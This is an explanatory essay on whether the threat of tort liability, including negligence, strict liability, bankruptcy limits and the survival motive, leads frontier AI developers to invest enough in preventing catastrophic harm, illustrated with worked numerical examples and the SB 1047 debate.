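# Does the threat of liability make AI companies invest enough in preventing catastrophes?

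## How liability is meant to make companies careful

Liability is the duty to pay for harm one has caused. It compensates victims, but lawyers and economists have also long valued it because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. People now debate whether that reason is strong enough for frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models might cause or enable catastrophic harm, meaning mass deaths, very large economic damage or even human extinction.

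Some people think the threat of lawsuits already makes AI companies invest enough in preventing a catastrophe, because the claims that followed one could destroy the company, and its owners have strong reason to avoid that. Others think liability falls short because no company can pay out more than it has. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) make this point in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* and conclude that lawsuits can supplement safety regulation but not replace it. Still others want to change the law so that liability gives companies enough incentive. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 episode of the podcast AXRP, the law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that American courts now give AI companies the right incentive but thinks they could "with some tweaks".

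### Who can sue, and for what

The relevant law is tort law. A tort is, roughly, any wrong other than a broken contract for which one private party can sue another, such as a car crash, a botched operation or a punch. The injured person (the plaintiff) asks a civil court to make the injurer (the defendant) pay money, called damages. Everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, so a passer-by can sue as well as a customer. In the United States, judges made most of these rules, which differ from state to state. The rules apply to new technologies without new legislation. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an online essay, calls tort liability "ambient" for this reason and notes that no law exempts software from it, though courts have only begun to work out what it requires of AI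 developers.

Most of the time the rule is negligence, under which the defendant pays only if it took less care than it reasonably should have. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff ordinarily has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty and breached it, that she suffered an injury of a kind the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, she has to show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them was direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could have anticipated harm of that sort.

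The requirement of a recognised injury can rule out claims for purely financial losses, which courts accept less readily than claims for physical injury or property damage. If a company's carelessness blacks out a city, a shopkeeper whose wiring catches fire has an ordinary claim, but a neighbour who only loses a week's sales may have none. Much of the damage in an economic catastrophe could be lost sales.

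Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of damage from rubble when someone blasts dynamite nearby and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. Strict liability applies because the law classes blasting and keeping a tiger as abnormally dangerous, meaning uncommon and very risky to others even when done carefully. Sellers of defective products also face a form of strict liability, but courts otherwise use it sparingly. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

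A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which aim to put her back where she was before the harm. If $3,000 of her property was wrecked, she gets $3,000, plus sums for any harms that are harder to price, such as pain. In rare cases she also receives punitive damages, which are meant to punish or deter. Weil told AXRP that current American law requires malice or recklessness before a jury may award punitive damages, and that the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to the compensatory award.

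### When the company cannot pay

A victim who wins a lawsuit can collect only what the defendant can pay. Under limited liability, a company's shareholders can lose only what they invested, so victims cannot collect any shortfall from shareholders' personal assets. When claims exceed the company's assets, the company usually goes bankrupt, and a court gathers the claims and divides the assets among the claimants.

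When a company is insolvent, how much victims recover depends heavily on the order in which claims are paid. Lenders with collateral, such as a mortgage on a data centre, generally have first claim on that collateral. Employees and tax authorities often have some priority too. Most countries rank tort victims with ordinary unsecured creditors, such as a supplier with an unpaid invoice, according to *Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency* (Casey and Gurrea-Martinez, 2026), though Spain, for example, ranks them higher. In a liquidation, shareholders receive something only after every creditor has been paid in full.

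Suppose a company has $50 billion in assets and owes $20 billion in fully secured loans, $10 billion in ordinary debts and $90 billion in judgments to its victims. The secured lenders are paid first, which leaves $30 billion for the other $100 billion of claims, so the victims collect 30 cents on the dollar. The lenders could have foreseen the danger and charged more interest. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez call the victims "non-adjusting" creditors because they could not protect themselves this way.

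Bankruptcy also changes how large numbers of victims pursue their claims. *The Mass Tort Claimants Bargain* (2024) describes the main tools: the court halts lawsuits everywhere, combines present and future claims in one proceeding, and lets claimants vote by class on a settlement that also binds those who voted against it. Asbestos cases were hard because claims often exceeded the company's total assets, in some cases many times over (*Chapter IV Claims*), and because some victims had breathed the fibres but did not yet know they would fall ill. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, and the threat of damages does not fully deter such a company.

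### The standard model of care

Compensating victims is a poor reason on its own to keep the liability system. Shavell (2005), in a survey of the field titled *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that lawyers, courts and litigants' time cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Insurance can compensate people far more cheaply. Shavell (2008), in a shorter work also titled *Liability for Accidents*, therefore concludes that the case for liability must rest in large part on the incentives it creates.

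The economist J. P. Brown first worked out those incentives formally in 1973. A company chooses how much to spend on care, x. Care covers whatever the company spends or gives up to make an accident less likely or less severe, including the profit it forgoes by delaying a product. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and each further dollar buys less safety than the one before. L is the loss that the company itself would bear. If the company looks only at its expected costs, it picks the x that minimises

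x + p(x)L.

The cost to society is x + p(x)H, where H is the total harm to everyone. If L equals H, the company's cost is the same as society's, so the same x minimises both. This holds even if the company is not benevolent. Economists say the company has internalised the harm, meaning that it bears a cost that would otherwise fall on others.

An invented example shows the size of the effect, with all amounts in billions of dollars. Let a catastrophe do harm of H = 1,000, or a trillion dollars. With no spending on care its chance is 1%, and spending lowers the chance along the curve

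p(x) = 0.01·exp(−x/0.5).

On this curve every additional $350 million or so halves the risk. (No real developer knows its own curve, and nothing in the argument depends on these particular numbers.) One more dollar of care reduces the company's expected loss by 0.02·L·exp(−x/0.5) dollars. The company keeps spending until that saving has dropped to exactly one dollar, which happens at

x = 0.5·ln(0.02·L).

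Putting this x into the curve gives a remaining risk of 0.5/L. The formula applies only when L is above 50. Below that, even the first dollar spent on care saves less than a dollar, so the company spends nothing.

With full liability, L is 1,000, so x is half the natural logarithm of 20, or about 1.5. The company spends about $1.5 billion, and the risk falls from 1% to 0.05%.

| Care | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm |
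|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.37% | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.14% | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.05% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 0.02% | 0.2 | 2.2 |

Raising safety spending from $1.5 billion to $2 billion would still make people safer, but the extra $500 million would prevent only about $300 million of expected harm.

So far the example has assumed strict liability, under which the company pays for any harm it causes. A negligence rule leads to the same spending for a different reason. Suppose the court requires the company to spend 1.5 on care. If the company complies, it owes nothing when a catastrophe happens, so its total cost is 1.5. If it spends less, it owes the full 1,000 when a catastrophe happens. Complying is cheaper, because the table shows that the company's expected total cost is above 2.0 at every lower level of spending.

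Negligence is much harder for a court to apply than strict liability, which only requires it to measure the harm. Under negligence, the court must also work out the right level of care, which requires knowing how risk falls as care increases, and then establish what the company did. The legal standard can't include precautions that a court can't observe, so the company has no legal reason to take them. But a company that is unsure how much care the court will require may spend too much on precautions to avoid being found negligent.

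### Whether to go ahead at all

Strict liability and negligence create different incentives when a company is deciding whether to build or release something at all. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) is the classic treatment of this difference. In the example, $0.5 billion of expected harm remains even after the best care. The company bears that cost under strict liability, while the victims bear it under negligence. Suppose that releasing a model would earn the company $1.8 billion before the cost of care. Under negligence, the company spends $1.5 billion on care, keeps $0.3 billion and releases the model. Under strict liability, it would also expect to pay for the remaining harm, which raises its costs to $2.0 billion, so it does not release the model. That is the better outcome if the $1.8 billion captures everything society gains from the model. Negligence has the same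 problem with any conduct that courts find hard to include in a standard of care, and Shavell gives research and development as an example.

Ramakrishnan disputes that the gap is so wide for AI. A court could find it careless to release a dangerous model at all, much as a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also doubts that the 1.8 would capture everything. Frontier models bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer, and a company that must pay for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit will hold back some models that were worth releasing. Both points seem partly right. The benefits to others are the more serious problem for strict liability, because they would count against it even if courts worked perfectly.

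### How the company's loss can differ from the harm

When the potential victims are customers who understand the risk, the market gives a company some incentive to be careful, because they will pay less for a dangerous product. But many victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers to the company that caused it, so the incentive to protect them has to come from somewhere other than the market. For them, the model's favorable result holds only to the extent that L is close to H.

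Liability can fall short for ordinary reasons. If only one harmful act in four ends in a judgment, the company expects to pay only a quarter of the cost of the harm it causes. Shavell gives the textbook remedy, which is to multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the chance that the injurer has to pay. In this example, damages would be four times the harm. This is the economic argument for punitive damages, and it depends little on whether the injurer acted with malice.

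Diffuse harm is a harder problem because it is spread over so many people, or is so hard to trace, that few victims can sue. Shavell gives an example in which the harm is 100, a lawsuit costs the victim 200, and a precaution costing 1 would cut the chance of harm from 100% to 1%. No victim sues, so the injurer never takes the precaution. Raising the damages would help in this case only if it made the lawsuit worth its cost.

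The disagreement about frontier developers is largely about the size of the gap between L and H. Those who think liability is enough can count the survival motive as a further reason for the company to be careful, which is the owners' wish to keep the future profits they would lose if the company failed. Their opponents reply that the gap is still far too large, or that only new law could close it.

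### What counts as enough

By the economic standard, a company takes enough care if it takes as much as it would if it bore all the expected harm itself. In the example, that means spending $1.5 billion. Weil says in the AXRP interview that a developer should be as cautious "as I would be if I owned the world". The standard is demanding because it counts harms too large for any company to pay for, but it still allows some risk. After the company spends $1.5 billion, a 1 in 2,000 chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe remains, and further spending counts as waste under this standard.

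It also leaves out fairness between the company and the people it endangers. Ramakrishnan thinks justice between injurer and victim is central to tort law but mostly sets it aside for frontier AI, reasoning that when risks are as large as a biological catastrophe, preventing harm plausibly outweighs everything else.

Some people reject the standard for extinction risks because it needs a figure for H, and they think no sum can represent the death of everyone and the loss of all later generations. Others object to weighing the risk against the cost of care at all, and hold that no company may impose such a risk for profit on people who never agreed to it. In the example, if H rises a thousandfold, to a quadrillion dollars, the best level of care rises only to about $5 billion, and a one-in-two-million chance of catastrophe remains. Anyone who accepts the method will accept that remaining risk,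 but its critics would want a fixed ceiling on the risk or a ban on the activity. Courts also could not enforce the standard after an extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. As Weil acknowledges, the developer's own people would die too, but that prospect would give them less reason for care than bearing the full loss of eight billion lives and all future civilisation.

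## The case that fear of ruin is incentive enough

A frontier developer whose model caused a catastrophe would probably go out of business. Victims would claim more than it owned, customers would leave, and a government might close whatever remained. The owners would lose the company's cash and data centres and all the profit they had expected it to earn later. Many managers would lose their jobs and, if they held shares, much of their wealth. Owners and managers therefore have a selfish reason to pay for any precaution that costs less than the expected loss it prevents, whether or not a regulator requires it.

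The argument has three premises: a catastrophe would ruin the company, the people in charge want it to survive, and they would notice the danger in time to act. Ruin is likely but not certain. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail. A bailout would remove much of the threat if it left the shareholders in place, but not if it wiped them out and handed the data centres to someone else, because the incentive depends only on the owners losing their investment.

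### Who makes the argument

Few people have publicly defended this whole argument. The closest are lawyers who think existing law already pushes developers towards safety. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts would hold AI makers strictly liable, but says negligence law can still push them towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, argues in the same article that consumer-protection and product-liability law can already do much of what is needed. Both were discussing AI harms in general, and neither claimed in the article that the pressure would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Van der Merwe and colleagues, in Lawfare, also expect the fear of judgments and costly settlements to improve safety practices, though not enough to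 replace regulation.

Anthropic came closer to making the full argument in 2024, in the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety protocols and outside audits for frontier models. According to The Nation (2024), the company wanted legislators to replace "broad pre-harm enforcement" with a "deterrence model". Developers would write their own safety plans, and a developer whose plan fell short of best practice would share liability if the shortfall materially contributed to a catastrophe. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic also objected to letting the state's attorney general sue for negligence when no disaster had happened. Anthropic was therefore willing to rely largely on liability after a catastrophe, though it wanted a new statute to define that liability.

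Most opponents of SB 1047 made other arguments. OpenAI warned that companies would leave California and wanted Congress to make the rules, according to Fortune. Chamber of Progress, in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, complained that developers would have to answer for anything users did with apps built on their models. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who supported the bill, remarked in *In Support of SB 1047* that people could presumably already sue a careless developer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, according to a California Assembly analysis.

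Some sceptics of regulation would even reduce developers' liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who opt into certification by private bodies be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball evidently doesn't think those lawsuits are what keeps developers careful.

The economist Robin Hanson seems more likely to hold this view. An online explainer, *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways ...?*, cites him for the view that competition and liability will limit harm from AI much as they limit harm from companies. For example, if a household robot stabs someone, the family will sue the manufacturer and buy a different brand next time. But Hanson's *Foom Liability* proposes extra damages that grow with the number of danger signs behind the harm, such as self-improvement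 or intentional deception, so he is not satisfied with current law.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, reached a similarly hopeful conclusion without mentioning courts. "If they're dangerous, people will not want them," he told The Hub (2023), so only people who mean harm have an incentive to build dangerous machines. Fortune (2023) quoted him the same month as saying, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." His precedents were nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, a plan for a nuclear-powered rocket, which their backers dropped as too dangerous. But the American government funded Orion, so its cancellation is weak evidence of what a company does when its own profits are at stake.

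### Losses that victims never collect

The threat of bankruptcy can deter a company even when its victims would collect little, because the owners can lose far more than the victims receive. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, but a court could sell its cash, buildings and chips for only $100 billion. The other $900 billion is the value of the profits investors expect in the future, which is lost when customers and staff leave after the catastrophe. If the catastrophe does $1 trillion of harm, the victims collect $100 billion while the owners lose the full $1 trillion. In the running example, those owners want the company to spend $1.5 billion on care, the same amount they would want if it could pay every victim in full.

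An insured company may pay its victims promptly and still be careless. Trout explains that insurance weakens a company's incentive to take care unless the insurer can monitor the company or set its premiums according to its risk.

The owners spend the right amount on care here only because their loss happens to equal the harm. If the harm were $10 trillion, they would still want to spend $1.5 billion, though the best amount would be about $2.6 billion.

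Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability gives a company a reason to take care even when the harm would far exceed what it could pay. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model cautiously, with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, or more profitably, with a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to prefer the cautious release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, caution might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care, in which case it would owe nothing. A general counsel can therefore tell the company's leaders that good testing and safeguards may save the company even if a catastrophe happens. Ramakrishnan thinks lawyers would have less influence under strict liability, where good practice is no defence.

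A second example from Ramakrishnan suggests how much this depends on what the owners have to lose. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe that does $200 billion of damage, and it can choose among several levels of safety. The last two columns show what each choice costs. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Safety regime | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to the company if liable | Expected cost to society |
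|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

Under strict liability, the company chooses the basic regime. Ramakrishnan says a negligence rule gives it a significant incentive to go further. That is true if a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, because the company can then pay $50 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive regime, complying costs $200 million, and the company does better to choose the basic regime and risk bankruptcy. The owners would want the comprehensive regime only if a catastrophe would cost them more than about $30 billion. A company with $5 billion of assets could well be worth that much if investors expect it to grow, so how much care it takes may depend more on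 its prospects than on its assets.

### How fear of bankruptcy can also reduce care

In 2017 the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric published a model of how much care companies take, which includes the future profits owners would lose if the company failed. As Trout explains it, the original owners lose these profits whether the company closes or its creditors take it over. The survival motive can affect healthy companies too. In *Debt Matters*, Gilpatric and Butler argue that firms facing uncertain demand try to avoid the costs of financial distress even when they are far from default.

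A company can fail because of a lawsuit or because its business earns too little. Spending on care makes a ruinous lawsuit less likely but leaves less money to survive a bad year. Evans and Gilpatric find that when lawsuits are the more likely cause of insolvency, care can exceed the efficient level, which is the level a company would choose if it could pay for all the harm. When poor profits are the more likely cause, care falls below even what a company that couldn't pay for all the harm would take if it had no future profits to protect. They find the same pattern whether care makes accidents rarer or less severe.

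A simplified version, which is not their own set of equations, fits the running example. Let A be the assets the owners would lose, F the future profits they would lose, and r(x) the chance that the company runs out of money for ordinary business reasons. The owners want the x that minimises

x + p(x)(A + F) + r(x)F.

Suppose each extra billion dollars spent on care adds k to the chance of running out of money. The owners then choose the same care as a company that has no such worry and would lose

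L = (A + F)/(1 + kF)

in a catastrophe. Let the harm be $1 trillion as before, with A at $200 billion and F at $1,800 billion.

| Company | Care ($ billion) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay for all the harm | 1.5 | 0.05% |
| Judgment-proof, with only its assets to lose | 0.7 | 0.25% |
| Also has future profits to lose, and only lawsuits threaten it | 1.8 | 0.025% |
| Also has future profits to lose, and each $1 billion of care adds one percentage point to the chance of running out of money | 0.4 | 0.48% |

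When only lawsuits threaten the company, a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm would cost its owners $2 trillion, so they spend more on prevention than the harm justifies. This can happen only if the company can't borrow against its future profits, or if the catastrophe destroys those profits too. Otherwise investors could lend it the $1 trillion it owed, and the owners would keep the rest. But when money is tight, each dollar spent on care costs the owners the equivalent of $19, because it puts $1.8 trillion of future profit at risk. In this example, care drops below the judgment-proof level once spending an extra billion dollars raises the chance of running out of money by more than half a percentage point.

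Economists have found other reasons a judgment-proof company might take too much care, but they are less reassuring about catastrophes. If a company is likely to go bankrupt, the money it spends on care would otherwise have gone to its victims, so its owners bear only part of the cost. Trout notes that this effect shrinks as accidents become less likely, which makes it negligible for rare disasters. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2006) shows that the excess never occurs where precautions only limit the size of the harm. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) finds that people who strongly dislike risk may take more care than richer people who could pay in full. That might apply to a founder whose whole fortune is in one company, but hardly to an investor with small stakes in hundreds.

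### Which threat is greater for AI developers

Companies in other industries seem to cause more harm when money runs short. *Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge, 2023) followed about 350 American firms that eventually went bankrupt. As bankruptcy approached, the rate at which they exceeded their water pollution limits rose by 50%. Their compliance returned to its earlier level after they filed. *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills* (Cohn and Deryugina, 2018) found that firms had more spills when their cash flow was low in the same year or in earlier years. Cash flow in later years made no difference, which suggests that the shortage of money came first. Spills also rose after outside events reduced firms' resources and fell after outside events increased them.

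These findings fit the model's prediction for struggling companies, but they don't prove that the survival motive is the cause. A company short of cash may be unable to afford maintenance, and Trout acknowledges a similar problem with studies of product safety and workplace injuries. Pollution violations are also far more common than catastrophes and usually far less ruinous, so managers may think about them differently.

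AI developers in 2026 don't all face the same threat of ruin. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division belong to companies with large profits from advertising. Another billion dollars of safety spending would barely change either parent's chance of insolvency. A catastrophe is more likely to ruin them, so their desire to survive should make them more careful. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on AI and on investors' belief in its future. If they fall behind, they could fail to raise their next round of funding.

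The kind of precaution also matters, because the model's result depends on how much a precaution changes each danger. Testing an AI model for dangerous biological knowledge, or guarding its files against theft, costs little compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that Ramakrishnan says frontier developers are together spending on the next generation of systems. Even a company that depends on its investors can buy much of this without endangering itself. Holding back a finished AI model for six months is riskier for the company, which loses revenue and perhaps customers while rivals catch up. The survival motive therefore probably supports the cheaper precautions at every frontier developer, but it may well work against long delays at the companies that most need new money.

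Evans and Gilpatric's model fits AI developers imperfectly. They assumed that a company's profits cluster around one likely value, but recognised that this could be wrong for a company launching a major new product, which may either succeed hugely or fail. That describes an AI developer rather well. Trout says that having two likely outcomes complicates the relation between a company's assets and its care but doesn't change the broad pattern. Evans and Gilpatric also had pollution in mind, where safety adds costs without improving the product. A safer AI model may be a better product, in which case some spending on care makes commercial failure less likely.

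### Whether the people in charge see the danger

Owners who badly want their company to survive will still underspend on care if they think a catastrophe is much less likely than it is. In the running example, owners with $1 trillion at stake who believe the danger is a tenth of its true size want to spend about $0.35 billion instead of $1.5 billion, and the real chance of catastrophe stays near 0.5%. Trout expects companies to underestimate the danger because the industry is young and full of start-ups whose founders tend to be optimists. Competition can also select for this error, because the company that goes ahead with a risky project is often the one that has underestimated the risk most. Ramakrishnan is more hopeful, and thinks that sophisticated companies, even if not fully rational, will respond when so much is at stake.

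But Ramakrishnan also worries that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from looking for danger. Test results can help show a jury that a company was careful, but they can also show that it knew about a risk and released the model anyway, which may expose it to punitive damages. Even a company whose managers want it to survive might therefore prefer not to run the test. Another California Assembly analysis quotes a statement by current and former employees of frontier developers, who said that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

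### Motives that are not liability

LeCun's argument depends on customers refusing to buy dangerous machines, so it would work just as well in a country without courts. According to the economic models that Trout reviews, that pressure weakens when customers can't see how safe a product is. Third parties can't apply it at all. LawAI, a legal research institute, writes that they "have no market leverage to demand safer design or operation". A hospital might drop a model that gives bad medical advice, but people who die in an epidemic that someone else started with a model's help may never have been its customers. Other customers might leave in disgust, but they would be reacting to the company's reputation and not to any harm the product did them.

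Some of the reputational damage that companies fear comes from lawsuits. Ramakrishnan cites a book on class actions which reports that, in several studies, the reputational harm from litigation deterred companies more than the money they lost in court. Negligence suits are especially damaging to reputations because plaintiffs have to investigate what the company knew and did. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI rushed the underlying model to market over the objections of safety researchers. An allegation like that can damage a company before any verdict. But reputation seems to add little deterrence when the harm falls on people who have no dealings with the company. When companies broke environmental rules, their market value fell by about as much as the legal penalties cost them, which suggests that damage to their reputations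 cost them little more. A catastrophe would draw far more attention than an ordinary pollution case, so these cases may understate the effect.

Executives might also die in the catastrophe, or lose their families. That risk gives them a strong reason to avoid a global pandemic or a loss of control over AI, even without tort law. It gives them much less reason to prevent a cyberattack on a distant country's power grid, which could kill thousands without harming anyone at the company. And an executive who believes a rival will build the same dangerous system anyway may not feel any safer after deciding not to build it.

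Ball's proposal would weaken some of these motives and leave others in place. A certified developer would no longer fear damages over customers' misuse of its models, and it would face fewer lawsuits that expose its internal decisions. But it could still lose customers after a disaster, and its executives would still want to protect their own lives.

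## The case that liability stops at what a company can lose

Even counting the survival motive, a company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth to them. An owner who would lose everything in a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm would lose no more in one that does $20 trillion. This is the main reason people give for thinking that liability falls short, and it is accepted by people who draw opposite conclusions from it. Weil rejects van der Merwe and colleagues' view that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives, but also writes that a company facing certain bankruptcy has "no further reason to care" how much more harm it might do.

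Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident the same as one that costs $30,000. In the model of care, L (the loss that the company itself would bear) is therefore the smaller of the harm H and whatever the owners have to lose. Shavell counted only present assets, but the same argument applies if future profits are included.

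The limit also affects which activities companies take up. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million. Such a company also has little reason to insure itself. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines laws that would require such insurance, among other remedies.

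### The shortfall in figures

Suppose a developer's owners have $100 billion to lose and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm. On the curve used so far, they want to spend about $0.35 billion on care, which leaves a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. If they could lose the full $1 trillion, they would want to spend $1.5 billion, and the chance would be 0.05%. The extra $1.15 billion would prevent $4.5 billion of expected harm.

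The same company would also release models that it should hold back. Its spending on care and its own expected loss come to about $0.85 billion, so it releases any model that earns more than that, even though the expected cost to society is $5.35 billion.

A richer company would also spend too little on prevention if the catastrophe were larger. If two million people died and courts valued each death at $10 million, the harm would be $20 trillion. Owners with $1 trillion to lose would spend $1.5 billion on prevention, leaving a 0.05% risk of catastrophe. If they had to bear the whole loss, they would spend $3 billion, and the risk would be 0.0025%, a twentieth as large.

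On this curve, the risk is too high by the ratio of the harm to what the owners can lose, so a harm 20 times their stake makes the risk 20 times too high. If risk instead fell roughly in inverse proportion to spending, the same harm would make it about 4.5 times too high, because a company that bore the whole loss would get less safety for its extra money.

Trout once treated this limit as the AI industry's main problem but has since concluded that other problems matter as much or more. Trout asks whether Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $80 billion in cash in case of a major accident, and guesses that they wouldn't. That guess may well be right for accidents that cost tens of billions of dollars, which the larger developers could pay for. It is less reassuring for a $20 trillion harm, because no company could realistically be required to hold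 anywhere near that much cash.

### How a negligence rule softens the problem

The figures so far assume strict liability. A negligence rule can lead companies to take more care, as Ramakrishnan argues, because a company that takes the required care owes nothing, and that is valuable even to a company that couldn't pay in full. Suppose the harm is $1 trillion, the court correctly requires $1.5 billion of care, and the company has $400 billion to lose. Its best alternative to complying is to spend about $1.04 billion on care and accept a 0.125% chance of losing everything, for a total expected cost of $1.54 billion. Complying costs less, so the company spends the $1.5 billion, whereas under strict liability it would have spent only $1.04 billion.

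The break-even point is about $368 billion, which is the harm divided by e (about 2.718). *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) explains the result as two opposing subsidies. A careless company that becomes insolvent pays for only part of the harm it does, while the negligence rule exempts a careful company from paying at all.

The table compares the two rules, assuming that the court always sets the correct standard. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

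| Owners could lose | Harm | Risk under strict liability | Risk under negligence | Risk if the company bore all the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 400 | 1,000 | 0.125% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.0025% |

A negligence rule makes a difference only for the company with $400 billion to lose. When the harm is $20 trillion, the right level of care costs $3 billion, but a company with $1 trillion to lose does better by spending $1.5 billion and risking liability. It would comply only if it had at least about $7.4 trillion to lose.

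Shavell assumed that care takes effort, not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, as it mostly does for an AI developer, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. This reversal comes from differences in how likely the company is to have to pay, so it should matter little for catastrophes that are very unlikely to begin with.

The greater difficulty is that the rule requires a court to find the right level of care on a curve that the developers themselves don't know, and to count harm that nobody could ever pay for. Weil doubts that courts would examine enough of what a developer does. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a developer ran the standard tests but not whether it should have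 trained or released the model at all. Ramakrishnan's case of the drug too harmful to sell suggests that some courts might go further.

If the court requires only half the right care, $0.75 billion, the company with $400 billion will spend that and no more. Its risk is then 0.22%, higher than under strict liability. But the company with $100 billion becomes safer. It ignored the correct standard because compliance cost $1.5 billion and carelessness cost only $0.85 billion. It will spend $0.75 billion to meet the lower standard, which cuts its risk from 0.5% to 0.22%. A modest standard can therefore get more care than a demanding one from a company with little to lose.

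Under a negligence rule, a careful company must also trust the court to clear it. After a disaster that killed thousands of people, a jury might blame the developer however careful it had been. If the company with $400 billion thinks the chance of that is more than about one in five, it goes back to spending $1.04 billion. It does the same if it would lose more than about $84 billion even after winning in court, because customers left or the government closed part of the business. The survival motive gives a company more reason for care under strict liability, but it also reduces the advantage of negligence, because winning in court doesn't prevent these losses.

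### Limiting a disaster that has begun

Shavell's model covers precautions that make an accident less likely. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest also consider precautions that make it less severe. A ship's navigation equipment helps prevent a wreck, while its lifeboats save people after one. If any wreck would bankrupt the ship's owner, the owner has no financial reason to buy lifeboats, because they don't change what the owner loses.

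A system for shutting down a released model quickly might limit the harm from a disaster without making one less likely, as lifeboats do on a ship. Suppose the system costs $3 billion and would cut the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion, and the chance of a disaster is 1% with or without it. The system would prevent $8 billion of expected harm. But a company with only $400 billion to lose would reduce its own expected loss from $4 billion to $2 billion, which saves it less than the system costs. The company therefore wouldn't buy the system, even though it could pay for the smaller disaster in full. Under strict liability, a company would need $500 billion to lose before the system was worth buying. Under a negligence rule that required the system, $300 billion would be enough, because a company that bought it would not be liable for the remaining harm.

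A shipowner who goes without lifeboats may spend more than the ideal amount on navigation, because a wreck will now cost more. If AI developers reason in this way, fear of ruin will lead them to test their models before release more readily than to prepare for an accident.

### When nobody is left to sue

No one could sue a company that caused human extinction. Weil thinks the same could be true of disasters well short of extinction, if they left no working courts. Trout (2024) calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem" in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*.

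The usual remedies fail in the case of extinction. Multiplying damages to make up for harms that never reach court works only if somebody sues on other occasions, and nobody can sue after an extinction. Others have suggested holding programmers, operators and the company liable together. That would add to the money available after an ordinary disaster, but Weil replies that it would do little good if no one were alive to sue or be sued.

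Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, and its owners have $1 trillion to lose. That chance adds nothing to the damages they expect to pay. But they would lose the company, so they should be willing to pay up to $100 million to remove the danger, leaving aside the value of their own lives. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people come to $80,000 trillion, so removing the danger is worth $8 trillion, even without counting later generations. If a delay that cost the company $1 billion removed the danger, the total benefit would be 8,000 times the cost, but the cost would still be ten times what the owners should be willing to pay.

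How much this limit matters depends on which disasters one expects. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, holds that most of the expected harm from AI comes from scenarios in which compensation would not be feasible. If so, liability does not address most of the expected harm. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible can set this argument aside and worry only about disasters after which courts would still function but the damages would exceed what a company can pay.

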